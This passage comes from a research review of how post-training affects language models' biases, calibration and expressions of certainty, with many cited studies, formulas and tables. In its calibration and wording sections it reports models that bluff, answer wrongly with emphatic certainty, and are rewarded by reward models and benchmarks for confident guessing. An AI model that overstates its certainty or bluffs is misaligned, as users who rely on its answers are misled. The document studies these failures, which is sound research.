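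Later work confirms that omission bias is common in tuned models but varies a great deal. For *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote 218 pairs of scenarios in which doing nothing leads to one outcome in the first scenario and the opposite outcome in the second. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer and left it badly injured and suffering. In the first version, the driver's friend will kill it painlessly only if the driver says to. In the second, the friend will do so unless the driver objects. A model that answers "no" to both "Will you have your friend euthanize the deer?" and "Will you stop your friend?" has chosen inaction both times, even though this leaves the deer alive in the first version and lets it be killed in the second.

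Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, answered "no" to both questions in 55% of pairs and "yes" to both in 1%. Random answers would have produced about 25% of each, so the model was biased toward "no". Within a model family, larger models answered "no" to both less often. The rate was 49% for the tuned Llama 3.1 8B and 11% for the 70B version. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate, 6%, but it answered "yes" to both in 23% of pairs, so its advice still depended on the situation's default.

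These rates probably overstate how often the problem arises, because Lee and colleagues selected scenarios on which simulated philosophers disagreed. Across all the valid scenarios, the average rate was about 17%, compared with 30% in the selected scenarios. The test also can't separate omission bias from a tendency to answer "no", since "no" always means inaction. It included neither base models nor human participants.

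Huang examined the "no" lean more closely in ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using 20 moral dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. An answer of "no" to a yes-no question combines three things: the word itself, its place in the printed list of options, and the rejection of what the question proposes. By reversing the question and the order of the options separately, Huang could measure the first two:

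d(yes first) = word + position, and d(no first) = word − position

Here d compares how often a model supports a course of action when "yes" expresses that support and when "no" does. It would be zero for a consistent model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning turned off, had a word effect of −0.70 and a position effect of −0.21. When "yes" is printed first, d is the sum of the two, −0.91, which is close to the largest possible lean towards "no". When "no" is printed first, the lean weakens to −0.49, because the model also favours the option printed last.

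To measure the third part, Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as "A" and "B". Sonnet 4.5 had almost no tendency to reject proposals as such. GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, had the opposite profile, with an ordinary yes-no lean close to zero but a lean of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict when the labels were neutral. This looks a little like people's tendency to agree, although the questions expressed no opinion to agree with.

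Models expressed the same moral views much more consistently when they explained their decisions in their own words or rated each option on a scale. This suggests that the yes-no bias mostly affects how a model turns a judgment into a short answer. The "no" lean from 2025 isn't a general property of post-trained models, since newer ones can lean either way or hardly at all.

Models vary in the same way on questions with right answers. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models whether conclusions followed from statements such as "Savir is probably going to be at the party". Some models leaned strongly towards "yes" and others towards "no". When the question contained no negation, for example, Qwen3 0.6B accepted 99.7% of the valid conclusions but rejected only 3% of the invalid ones.

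Some of the reactions to wording in that experiment may not be errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 61 percentage points lower when a question began "Is it not correct that" or "Is it not valid to conclude that" than when it used "incorrect" or "invalid". But English speakers often use "Is it not correct that" to invite agreement, and a person might well answer "yes" too. Hasan and colleagues had no human participants, so they couldn't tell a misreading from a normal reading of an ambiguous question.

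### Gains and losses

Recent tuned models show large framing effects on problems like the one about 600 lives. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) tested four scenarios (a disease outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire), each with a gain and a loss version. All six models chose the sure option less often when the question described losses. The gap was 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 79 for Llama 4 Maverick, which chose the sure option 84% of the time with gains and 5% with losses.

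The models' framing effect is clearly in the same direction as people's, but it's less clear that its size is exaggerated. Students who saw the same scenarios with little or no extra information had a gap of only 19 points. However, they answered the gain questions first, and those were about different topics from the loss questions, so the 19 points don't measure framing alone. In Tversky and Kahneman's original experiment, the gap was 50 points, which is in the middle of the models' range.

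Framing also affects advice, though it rarely reverses it. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 240 important decisions, such as whether to have a treatment or make an investment. One version of a question might mention an 80% chance of success and another a 20% chance of not succeeding. The recommendation changed in 32.4% of matched cases. Nearly all these changes were to or from "uncertain", and only 0.63% of cases went from "yes" to "no" or the reverse. The most common change was from "uncertain" to "no" when the question mentioned failure.

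Loss wording therefore made the models more cautious here, whereas it made them gamble in the 600-lives problem. These results are compatible because a model that reads about a treatment's failure rate can avoid the risk by turning the treatment down, but in the 600-lives problem it can avoid a certain loss only by gambling.

Both studies tested only tuned models, so neither shows that post-training caused the effect. *CogBias* (2026) describes earlier research in which instruction-tuned models sometimes reacted more strongly to gain and loss wording, but no recent experiment seems to have compared base models with their own tuned versions on the classic problem. The closest evidence is a comparison of 20 models by Ge and colleagues, summarised by Chandramouli and Gernand, in which conversational models were sensitive to the framing and reasoning models were not. That suggests the kind of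 post-training matters, although the two groups may differ in other ways.

### Paraphrased questions

Most prompts vary in ordinary ways that psychologists have no name for. One user asks "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" and another asks "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, gave paraphrases like these to the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, using 1,000 questions from each of two trivia collections. They sampled 12 answers per question and converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then calculated how much of the variation in meaning came from the paraphrases:

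ρ = variation between paraphrases / total variation

With two paraphrases and six answers to each, ρ was 34% for the base model and 38% for the chat model on one collection, and 26% and 32% on the other. In this setup, ρ would be about 17% for a model unaffected by phrasing, because random differences between answers produce some variation between the answers to one paraphrase and the answers to the other. With six paraphrases and two answers to each, ρ differed by only about one percentage point between the base and chat models.

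Cox and colleagues conclude that the chat model is more sensitive to phrasing. But ρ is a ratio, and it can also rise because a model's answers to the same wording vary less. Suppose the variation between paraphrases is 2 units and the variation among answers to the same paraphrase is 4, so that ρ is 33%. If tuning reduces the variation among answers to 3 and doesn't change the variation between paraphrases, ρ rises to 40%, although the paraphrases make no more difference than before. RLHF is known to make answers less varied, so this could account for much of a gap of four to seven points.

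Other evidence points the same way but is not conclusive. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) used a broader measure of sensitivity that covers spelling errors and format changes as well as paraphrases. Models with conventional instruction tuning were often more sensitive than their base models, and Llama 3 8B was more sensitive with every training set. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work and draws the more moderate conclusion that instruction tuning improves average performance but leaves sensitivity to prompts largely intact.

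Few studies have tested this directly. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) notes that most research compares different models instead of measuring the same one before and after training. Even a direct comparison can depend on the wording researchers choose. *Represented but misread* (2026) measured how post-training changed models' ability to judge the authorship of texts. The average effect was 0.43 on a standard scale of how well the answers told texts apart, but changing the prompt shifted the estimated effect by 0.30. Only 8 of 18 comparisons showed a decline with all three prompts. With only one prompt, post-training could therefore appear to harm this ability, leave it unchanged or even improve it.

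### Which sensitivities are human?

Omission bias is the human bias that post-training most likely strengthens, but the direct evidence comes from one Llama model and its base. Many tuned models also show a strong gain-loss framing bias, as people do, but its origin in the models is still unknown. RLHF seems to have weakened some humanlike reactions in Llama 2, including its tendency to be swayed by leading statements.

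The increased reaction to typos is not humanlike, since typos barely change people's answers. The lean towards "no" in some chat models and the attraction to particular labels or positions are probably not humanlike either, although people also mildly prefer options at the top of a list. Greater sensitivity to paraphrases is plausible, but the measured differences are small and depend on the method. On this evidence, post-training has not made models more sensitive to wording in general, and much of the sensitivity it seems to add is to changes people would ignore.

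## Why does post-training damage calibration?

A model can be poorly calibrated even when most of its answers are right, for example if it gives 95% confidence to a set of answers of which only 80% are correct. Base models tend to be well calibrated, and post-trained models tend to be worse. This comparison is easier to interpret than the one for the certainty effect, where a base model can get a low bias score by accident if it ignores the question. A base model that is right 90% of the time when it is 90% confident, and 50% of the time when it is 50% confident, must be responding to what the question asks.

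### How to measure the gap

The expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy in groups of similarly confident answers, often ten:

ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

Here N is the number of answers, n_g is the number in group g, and the last two terms are the share of correct answers and the average confidence in that group. The table shows 100 answers in three groups.

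| Average confidence | Answers | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 80% | 0.15 |
| 75% | 30 | 70% | 0.05 |
| 55% | 20 | 60% | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.10. The average confidence is 81% and the accuracy is 73%, so the model is overconfident by 8 points overall. The ECE is higher because it adds the last group's underconfidence to the overconfidence in the other groups instead of subtracting it.

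*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how researchers group answers by confidence. A model can also reach an ECE of zero by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, so a low ECE doesn't show that a model can tell its correct answers from its wrong ones.

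### Early results from Anthropic and OpenAI

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic's models on multiple-choice questions. The largest base models gave probabilities that closely matched their accuracy when they could see the options and answer with a letter. A version trained with RLHF looked badly miscalibrated, but the same adjustment largely corrected this on three tests.

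The adjustment was to raise the temperature, which makes a model's probabilities more even. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. With T = 2.5, the value Kadavath and colleagues used, a split of 97% to 3% becomes 80% to 20%. Since this keeps the options in the same order, the improvement in calibration suggests that RLHF had exaggerated the base model's preferences among answers without reordering them much.

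The formula for the optimum of RLHF shows how this could happen. Suppose that the reward for an answer rises with the logarithm of its probability under the reference model, so that r(y) = c × log π_ref(y). The optimum then becomes

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + c/β)

This raises every probability to the same power, as lowering the temperature does. If c/β is 1.5, a temperature of 2.5 fully reverses it. Real rewards won't follow this pattern exactly, and Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature could correct.

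OpenAI published a similar comparison for GPT-4 in 2023, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints its charts. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and clearly worse afterwards. Developers have since stopped reporting such results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the public reports on nine newer models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Olmo 3. Evidence on newer models has to come from outside researchers, who can make before-and-after comparisons only when the base model is public.

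### Why text prediction favours calibration

Base models show good calibration even though nobody trains them for it. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation based on the log loss, the penalty that models are trained to minimise when they learn to predict text. For each piece of text, it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave that text.

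Suppose a model gives answer A 70% probability and answer B 30% on a set of questions where A is correct 60% of the time and B is correct the other 40%. Its average loss is −(0.6 × log 0.7 + 0.4 × log 0.3), or about 0.696. If it gave A 60% instead, the loss would fall to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment based only on its confidence could reduce its loss.

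The rest of the argument is less certain. It assumes that training finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn, an assumption supported by partial proofs. The adjustment is also easy to learn only if the model has information about its eventual answer before it starts writing. To make "Paris" a less likely answer, the model has to change the probability of its first word, and the answer could be worded as "Paris", "It's Paris" or a longer sentence.

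To test this condition, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 base models. Each add-on had to predict, from the question alone, how often the model would reach each possible answer. The training did not take into account whether those answers were correct. The models were well calibrated when the add-on predicted their answers well, and poor calibration occurred mostly when it failed to do so.

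Rewards work differently. If a model receives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and chooses A with probability q, its expected reward is

0.6 × q + 0.4 × (1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2 × q

The expected reward is highest when q is 1. Reducing q from 70% to 60%, which improved the log loss, lowers the expected reward from 0.54 to 0.52. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) likewise notes that maximising expected reward can leave a model with most of its probability on a single answer. In preference training, the penalty for drifting from the reference model limits this effect, unless the penalty is weak. Reward training therefore lacks the incentive that produces calibration in base models, though it need not ruin calibration.

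Log loss trains a model to match its training text, whether or not that text is true. If most web pages on a subject repeat a myth, a base model can predict those pages well and be confidently wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore wouldn't expect good calibration on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. But Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on it when the prompt listed the answer options, so the question format may matter too.

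A calibrated model can also produce many falsehoods. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, because birthdays follow no pattern it could learn. A post-trained model could say "I don't know" instead, which would make it more truthful, but its answers would no longer match the distribution of the training text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) suggests that developers have been accepting worse calibration in exchange for fewer false statements. This argument is about calibration as a match with the training text, though, and doesn't explain why a model would become more confident in the wrong answers it still gives.

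### More than 650 evaluations

A model can word the same answer in many ways, so Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. If 35 of the 50 mean "Paris", the model's answer is Paris and its confidence is 70%. They ran more than 650 evaluations on base and post-trained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions covered trivia, difficult facts, school maths and competition maths.

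Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered in a single word or a sentence. Size made little difference, although Kadavath and colleagues had found that larger models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

The base version of Mistral 7B and a version with only instruction tuning were fairly well calibrated, but a version that also had DPO was much worse. This fits the theory, since instruction tuning keeps the log loss, which rewards a model for predicting text, while DPO rewards it for predicting which of two answers a rater preferred. DPO's penalty is also logarithmic, but a model can minimise it while being far too confident in its answers.

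Step-by-step reasoning separately made base models underconfident on maths problems. For example, 30 of a model's 50 attempts at a school maths problem might reach the right answer, while the other 20 make various mistakes. The most common answer is then correct, but the model's confidence in it is only 60%. If this happens on most questions, accuracy is close to 100% and confidence is far below it.

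This is consistent with the theory, because a model that has to work through a problem can't predict its final answer at the start. Post-trained models that reasoned step by step were also underconfident on school maths, but overconfident on competition maths. A study that compares a base model's quick answers with a post-trained model's reasoned ones would therefore mix the effects of post-training and reasoning, which can shift confidence in opposite directions.

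### Training on checkable answers

If rewarding the best guess is enough to cause overconfidence, overconfidence should also appear in training that doesn't use human preferences. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports such a case. Reinforcement learning on maths problems with checkable answers raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and one measure of its calibration error on a 2024 maths competition rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Qwen3-8B had already been through post-training and was miscalibrated at the start, so the experiment shows only what this further stage added.

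*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) found that training models to reason had mixed effects on their calibration on trivia questions. A model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone had an expected calibration error of 0.156, which was 0.042 higher than its non-reasoning counterpart's. Models that learned only from written examples of reasoning also became worse calibrated, but those that had both kinds of training improved.

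These results are hard to explain if the log loss always protects calibration and rewards always damage it. Training on examples uses the log loss, which encourages calibration only on text like the examples, and trivia questions may be quite different from worked maths problems. Developers also trained the models in different ways, so the order of the stages may not have caused the difference.

### Six pairs of models

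*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) provides the broadest recent comparison of multiple-choice answers. It tests six base models and their post-trained versions on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions from 57 subjects. It also tests the post-trained models with and without the chat format, the markers that separate a user's message from the assistant's reply.

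| Model | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained without chat format | ECE, post-trained with chat format | Accuracy, base → post-trained with chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 63% → 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 74% → 79% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 68% → 73% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 81% → 83% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 49% → 58% |
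| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 73% → 74% |

Post-training made every model more accurate and worse calibrated. On average, it raised the expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.13 without the chat format, and the format added another 0.03. Most of the damage is therefore in the model itself and doesn't depend on the chat format. The higher accuracy makes the worse calibration more striking, because a model that is right more often has less room to be overconfident.

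The second group, which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call "instruction-tuned", consists of finished assistants, so the comparison can't show which stage of training damaged their calibration. The researchers cite earlier work that attributes the damage to instruction tuning and machine-written training data. The Mistral comparison suggests that preference training is the cause instead, but it covers only one model family.

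Other measurements of post-trained models show calibration errors of similar size. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports an ECE of 0.21 for GPT-4o, and 0.25 on medical questions for a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained with instruction tuning and DPO. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o gave a confidence of exactly 1.0 on 23% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o mini did so on 46%.

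### Confidence in its own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that post-trained models are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. They presented each of a question's four options either as the model's earlier reply or as part of the user's message, then asked the model how likely that option was to be correct.

On average, models were 16 points more confident in their "own" answer when the researchers used the probability of the word "true", 18 points when the model stated a percentage, and 27 points when it chose from a scale running from "very low" to "very high". This ownership bias varied a lot between models. On the verbal scale, it was 46 points for Qwen3 30B but only 2.5 for Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-5.2, a closed model from OpenAI, showed differences of 8 to 22 points.

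Only one of the four options can be correct, so a consistent model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average totals ranged from 198% to 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and from 135% to 243% when they came from the user. Attributing the answers to the user reduced the overconfidence but didn't remove it.

Some extra confidence would be reasonable if the model had chosen the answer itself, since a chosen answer is more likely to be right than a random option. But the researchers supplied all four options, including those the model would have rejected. They also changed the wording of the percentage question slightly, from "your answer" to "the answer", which may account for a little of the difference.

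Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would cause the opposite bias by making a model more confident in the user's answers. The observed bias fits better with the experiment by Gupta and colleagues, in which a made-up earlier reply was one of the cues that could draw a model towards a wrong answer.

It isn't clear that post-training created the ownership bias, because the experiment relies on chat roles that base models don't have. Kadavath and colleagues found a related problem in base models, which had more trouble judging answers they had generated than answers from elsewhere. This can happen even if a model can't identify who wrote an answer, because it mostly generates answers to which it already gives a high probability.

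### Is overconfidence a human error?

Psychologists have often described overconfidence as one of the most reliable findings about human judgment. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy for the calibration*, a study of how people estimate probabilities, also reviews some researchers' objection that experimenters choose too many tricky questions, on which the usual clues are misleading. When experimenters instead sample questions at random from a natural set, overconfidence often shrinks or disappears.

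Whether people are overconfident also depends on the task. In an experiment in *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test*, participants answered 6.6 of 10 general-knowledge questions correctly but thought they had got 5.9 right. On three reasoning puzzles with tempting wrong answers, they got 1.9 right but estimated 2.4. They were about equally accurate on the two tests, so difficulty doesn't explain why they were underconfident on one and overconfident on the other. This makes it hard to call the MMLU results humanlike, since many MMLU questions test knowledge and no human participants answered them in the six-pair comparison.

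Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, gave people and models the same kind of yes-no reasoning problems, which they generated so that the problems were unlikely to be in any training text. People were right 66% of the time and thought they were right 70% of the time, so they were overconfident by 4 points. Five post-trained models were overconfident by 20 points (OpenAI's o1) to 60 points (GPT-3.5).

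People and the models also differed in how their accuracy changed with confidence. When people were completely certain, they were right 81% of the time, close to the result for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. When they thought they were guessing, they were right 54% of the time. Their accuracy fell by only about 5 points for each 10-point fall in confidence, compared with about 25 points for GPT-4o and o1. People's confidence therefore varied more than their accuracy justified, while the models' confidence varied much less than it should have.

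A closer parallel is the hard-easy effect. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as *The effect of clinical experience, judgment task difficulty and time pressure* found with nurses in a clinical simulation. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in 11 post-trained models. Across all tests, the models were 88% confident and 79% accurate.

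One of those tests gave a model a person's sex and minimum age, then asked it to guess the person's age at death and state the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. The researchers could calculate the true chance from US life tables. When a guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34%, but the true chance was 10%. When it could be off by 20 years, their average confidence was 81% and the true chance was 92%.

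This resemblance can arise without shared irrationality. If half the questions on a quiz are hard, with 50% accuracy, and half are easy, with 90%, someone who can't tell them apart and is 70% confident throughout is perfectly calibrated overall. But once the experimenter sorts the questions by difficulty, that person looks 20 points overconfident on the hard ones and 20 points underconfident on the easy ones. *Relation between Belief and Performance in Perceptual Decision Making* attributes the human effect to information that the experimenter has and the participant lacks. *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence* reproduces the effect with a decision model that follows the rules of probability.

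The question in the life-table test stated how close the guess had to be, so the models had the relevant information, and the quiz explanation doesn't fully account for their results. Michael and colleagues attribute the effect to confidence that changes too little with difficulty, in both models and people. Neither they nor Sun and colleagues tested base models, so post-training may not have caused either pattern.

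### Imitation or the best guess?

One possible explanation is that models copy human overconfidence from text. In the life-table test, 91% of the chat models' confidence estimates were multiples of 5%, which is a sign of copying because people also tend to use round numbers. But base models' answer probabilities are well calibrated, and copying should be most visible in those models because they have learned little except to predict what people write.

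When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked base Qwen3 4B to state its confidence as a percentage, its ECE was 0.45, compared with 0.04 for its answer probabilities. Part of this gap comes from the method, which asked about each option separately. But human text contains few examples of people giving accurate percentages for their own answers, so imitating it may well not teach a model to state its confidence accurately. Post-training made the stated percentages less calibrated, with an ECE of 0.65 in the chat format.

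The other explanation is that developers reward the best guess. Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who is 30% sure should guess, because guessing earns 0.3 points on average and a blank earns none. Of ten popular tests for language models, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most. A developer who selects models by their scores on such tests will tend to favour models that guess.

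On this account, models and students both bluff because the same scoring rule rewards them for it, so neither has to copy the other. Kalai and colleagues add that people learn the value of admitting uncertainty outside school, whereas developers judge models mainly by tests. Bluffing differs from overconfidence, however, because a student can guess and know that it's a guess. The exam analogy explains why a model answers at all, but not why it puts so much probability on one answer. The earlier calculation explains that, because expected reward is highest when the model puts 100% on one answer.

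For answer probabilities, the best-guess explanation has much better support. It accounts for the good calibration of base models, the damage to calibration in the DPO version of Mistral, and the rise in Qwen3-8B's confidence without human feedback. It also fits the success of the temperature adjustment, because a model that has only learned to favour its most likely answers more strongly should still rank them in roughly the same order.

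Rewarding correct answers is a weaker explanation for poor calibration in the confidence that models state. The reward is the same whether the model adds "I'm 60% sure" or "I'm 99% sure", and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) notes that such a reward contains no information about how confident a model should be. Human raters may mark down hedged answers, so they are a more plausible source of pressure on what models say about their certainty.

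Reward training doesn't always leave stated confidence poorly calibrated. In the life-table test by Michael and colleagues, five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.04, compared with 0.15 for six chat models. Their stated confidence also correlated more strongly with the true chance of being right (0.94, compared with 0.48). The reasoning models were mostly larger and more capable, so their training may not explain the difference, but the results show that a post-trained model can state its confidence accurately on at least some tasks.

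## Why do post-trained models sound more certain than they should?

A model can sound too certain even if its probabilities are well calibrated. For example, a model asked for the capital of Mauritania might give Nouakchott a probability of 60% and still write "It's Nouakchott." The sentence conveys no doubt, and most users never see the probability.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of phrase that models add to their answers. Weakeners signal doubt ("I'm not sure, maybe it's") and strengtheners signal certainty ("I'm 100% certain it's"). An answer with neither is a plain statement.

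Fixing a model's probabilities doesn't necessarily fix its wording. Raising the temperature largely repaired the probabilities of the RLHF model that Kadavath and colleagues tested, but when Zhou and colleagues tried the highest temperatures available, their models still used more strengtheners than weakeners. That makes sense, because raising the temperature doesn't change whether "I'm sure" is more likely than "maybe".

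Adding more weakeners also won't help unless they appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and adds "maybe" to 20 answers at random. A user who ignores those 20 will, on average, avoid 8 errors but lose 12 correct answers. The other 80 answers are still only 60% correct, although they look safer because "maybe" seems to mark the doubtful ones.

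### Certain wording on wrong answers

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues gave nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic 284 MMLU questions. They asked each question with 49 different prompts, which produced about 125,000 answers. One prompt just asked the question, and the others also asked the model to explain its reasoning, express its certainty, or do both.

With the ordinary prompt, only 5% of answers expressed certainty or doubt. This rose to 16% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and 65% when it asked about certainty. Averaged over all prompts except the ordinary one, 20% of answers had a strengthener and 14% had a weakener. Six of the nine models used significantly more strengtheners than weakeners.

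Answers with strengtheners were wrong 47% of the time, compared with 68% for answers with weakeners and 75% for random guessing. The wording therefore gave some indication of accuracy, but answers with strengtheners were still wrong almost half the time. Some prompts told the model to use "expressions of certainty", which probably raised that error rate, since a model following the instruction would sound certain whether or not it had good grounds.

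The researchers then compared models at different stages of training. The GPT-3 base model and the instruction-tuned davinci-002 used more weakeners than strengtheners, while davinci-003, the version with RLHF, did the opposite. The base and chat versions of Llama 2 showed the same reversal, except that the smallest chat model used more weakeners than strengtheners in the main experiment. Only the GPT-3 family included a version with instruction tuning alone, so the evidence that RLHF caused the reversal depends heavily on two models whose training OpenAI never fully described.

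If base models reflect how people write, RLHF moved these models away from human habits. Their certainty more likely comes from what people prefer when they compare answers than from how people write.

### What raters and reward models prefer

Zhou and colleagues tested this idea on a public reward model from OpenAssistant. They had it score answers to questions about capital cities, with 30 common phrases used across the answers. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners (phrases that express certainty) 0.82 and weakeners (phrases that express uncertainty) −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these gaps imply that raters would prefer a plain statement to a weakener 99.7% of the time, and a strengthener to a weakener 94% of the time.

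These scores would explain both habits of the post-trained models. A plain statement normally scores best, and the models nearly always produced one. When the prompt requires the model to express its certainty, a strengthener scores best. However, the developers of the nine models used their own reward models, which may have scored these phrases differently.

The researchers also examined four datasets used to train the OpenAssistant model. Strengtheners appeared in 2.72% of the chosen texts and 2.95% of the rejected ones, so raters did not favour emphatic wording. Weakeners appeared in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose texts with weakeners 9% less often than they chose plain texts and 8% less often than they chose texts with strengtheners.

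Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty. But the preference they found is small, and raters who cared only about accuracy would also reject more answers with weakeners, because those answers are wrong more often. One of the four datasets is described as synthetic, so it may not record human judgments.

Even if raters were judging only accuracy, a reward model could learn from their verdicts that hedges go with bad answers. It might then penalise a hedge on a good answer. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested for this by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers without changing anything else. They argue that a reward model that can recognise correct answers should rank the versions like this:

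r(C) ≥ r(C + U) ≥ r(I + U) ≥ r(I)

Here C is a correct answer, I is an incorrect one, and U is the added uncertainty. Adding uncertainty should lower the score of a correct answer slightly and raise the score of an incorrect one, but an incorrect answer should never score higher than a correct one.

None of the five reward models followed this ranking reliably. They usually gave a wrong answer a higher score without a hedge than with one. Hedging the correct answer also reduced how often they ranked it above a wrong one, by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop was 9.4 points for the OpenAssistant model and 22.6 to 30.6 points for the four newer ones. The newer models aren't necessarily more biased. The OpenAssistant model was often little better than chance at picking correct answers, so its accuracy could not fall as far. But good reward models clearly have the problem too. Skywork-Llama-8B,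 one of the newer four, led a public ranking of reward models, yet on school maths questions it scored a hedged correct answer above an unhedged wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

Fein and colleagues didn't train language models with these reward models, so they didn't measure how much the penalty would affect an assistant's answers.

### Confidence stated as a number

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested how stated confidence affects the scores that reward models give to answers. They used RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. They put an instruction before each prompt to rate confidence from 0 to 10, and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each answer. The rating was a random whole number from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low confidence.

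The reward models generally scored better answers above worse ones when there were no confidence ratings. When they scored two copies of the same answer, one with high confidence and one with low, they consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, even for the worse answers. When the better answer had low confidence and the worse answer had high confidence, the worse answer scored higher far more often than it had without ratings. The size of this bias varied between reward models, and it was smaller without the instruction to rate confidence.

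Leng and colleagues note that the datasets used to train reward models rarely include requests for confidence ratings. Raters had therefore seldom judged such ratings, and the reward models probably learned their preference for confidence from other kinds of wording.

In a similar test, Fein and colleagues had reward models choose between "low", "medium" and "high" confidence for a given answer. The correlation between the chosen label and whether the model had identified the correct answer was almost zero for the OpenAssistant model and between 0.07 and 0.35 for the others. The newer reward models' choices are therefore only weakly related to correctness.

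Leng and colleagues also compared language models before and after RLHF. The instruction-tuned versions gave a wider range of confidence ratings, while the versions with RLHF or DPO mostly gave high ones. But for Llama 3 8B, the expected calibration error of the stated confidence fell after RLHF in 9 of 12 comparisons. This seems to contradict the claim that RLHF makes models more overconfident.

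This is because the model also became more accurate. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On school maths problems with step-by-step answers, RLHF raised accuracy from 55% to 74% and lowered the ECE from 0.44 to 0.26, which implies that average confidence rose from about 98.5% to 99.6%. The same calculation gives a rise of 0.2 to 2.3 percentage points in each of the 12 comparisons.

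RLHF therefore seems to have slightly raised this model's stated confidence, as expected from the reward models' bias. But the instruction-tuned version's average stated confidence was already at least 86% on every test, so most of the model's overconfidence was there before RLHF. For Mistral 7B, RLHF made little difference to the ECE in most comparisons.

### How people respond to the wording

Zhou and colleagues tested how users read these phrases by showing 25 people in the US difficult questions about capital cities. The participants saw only the first words of an AI agent's answer, such as "I'm certain it's", and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up later. They relied on 89% of answers with strengtheners, 86% of plain statements and 10% of answers with weakeners. Some phrases fell in between, such as "I'm fairly sure it's" (68%) and "I believe it's" (64%).

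A plain answer therefore sounds almost as confident as an emphatic one, so a model that rarely expresses doubt will seem confident in nearly everything it says. This makes the 5% figure for ordinary prompts more important than the strengtheners.

In a longer version of the experiment, participants played 50 rounds and learned after each one whether the agent had been right. They gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for looking the answer up. Half of the agent's answers were wrong. When strengtheners always marked correct answers and weakeners always marked wrong ones, participants made the right choice 97% of the time.

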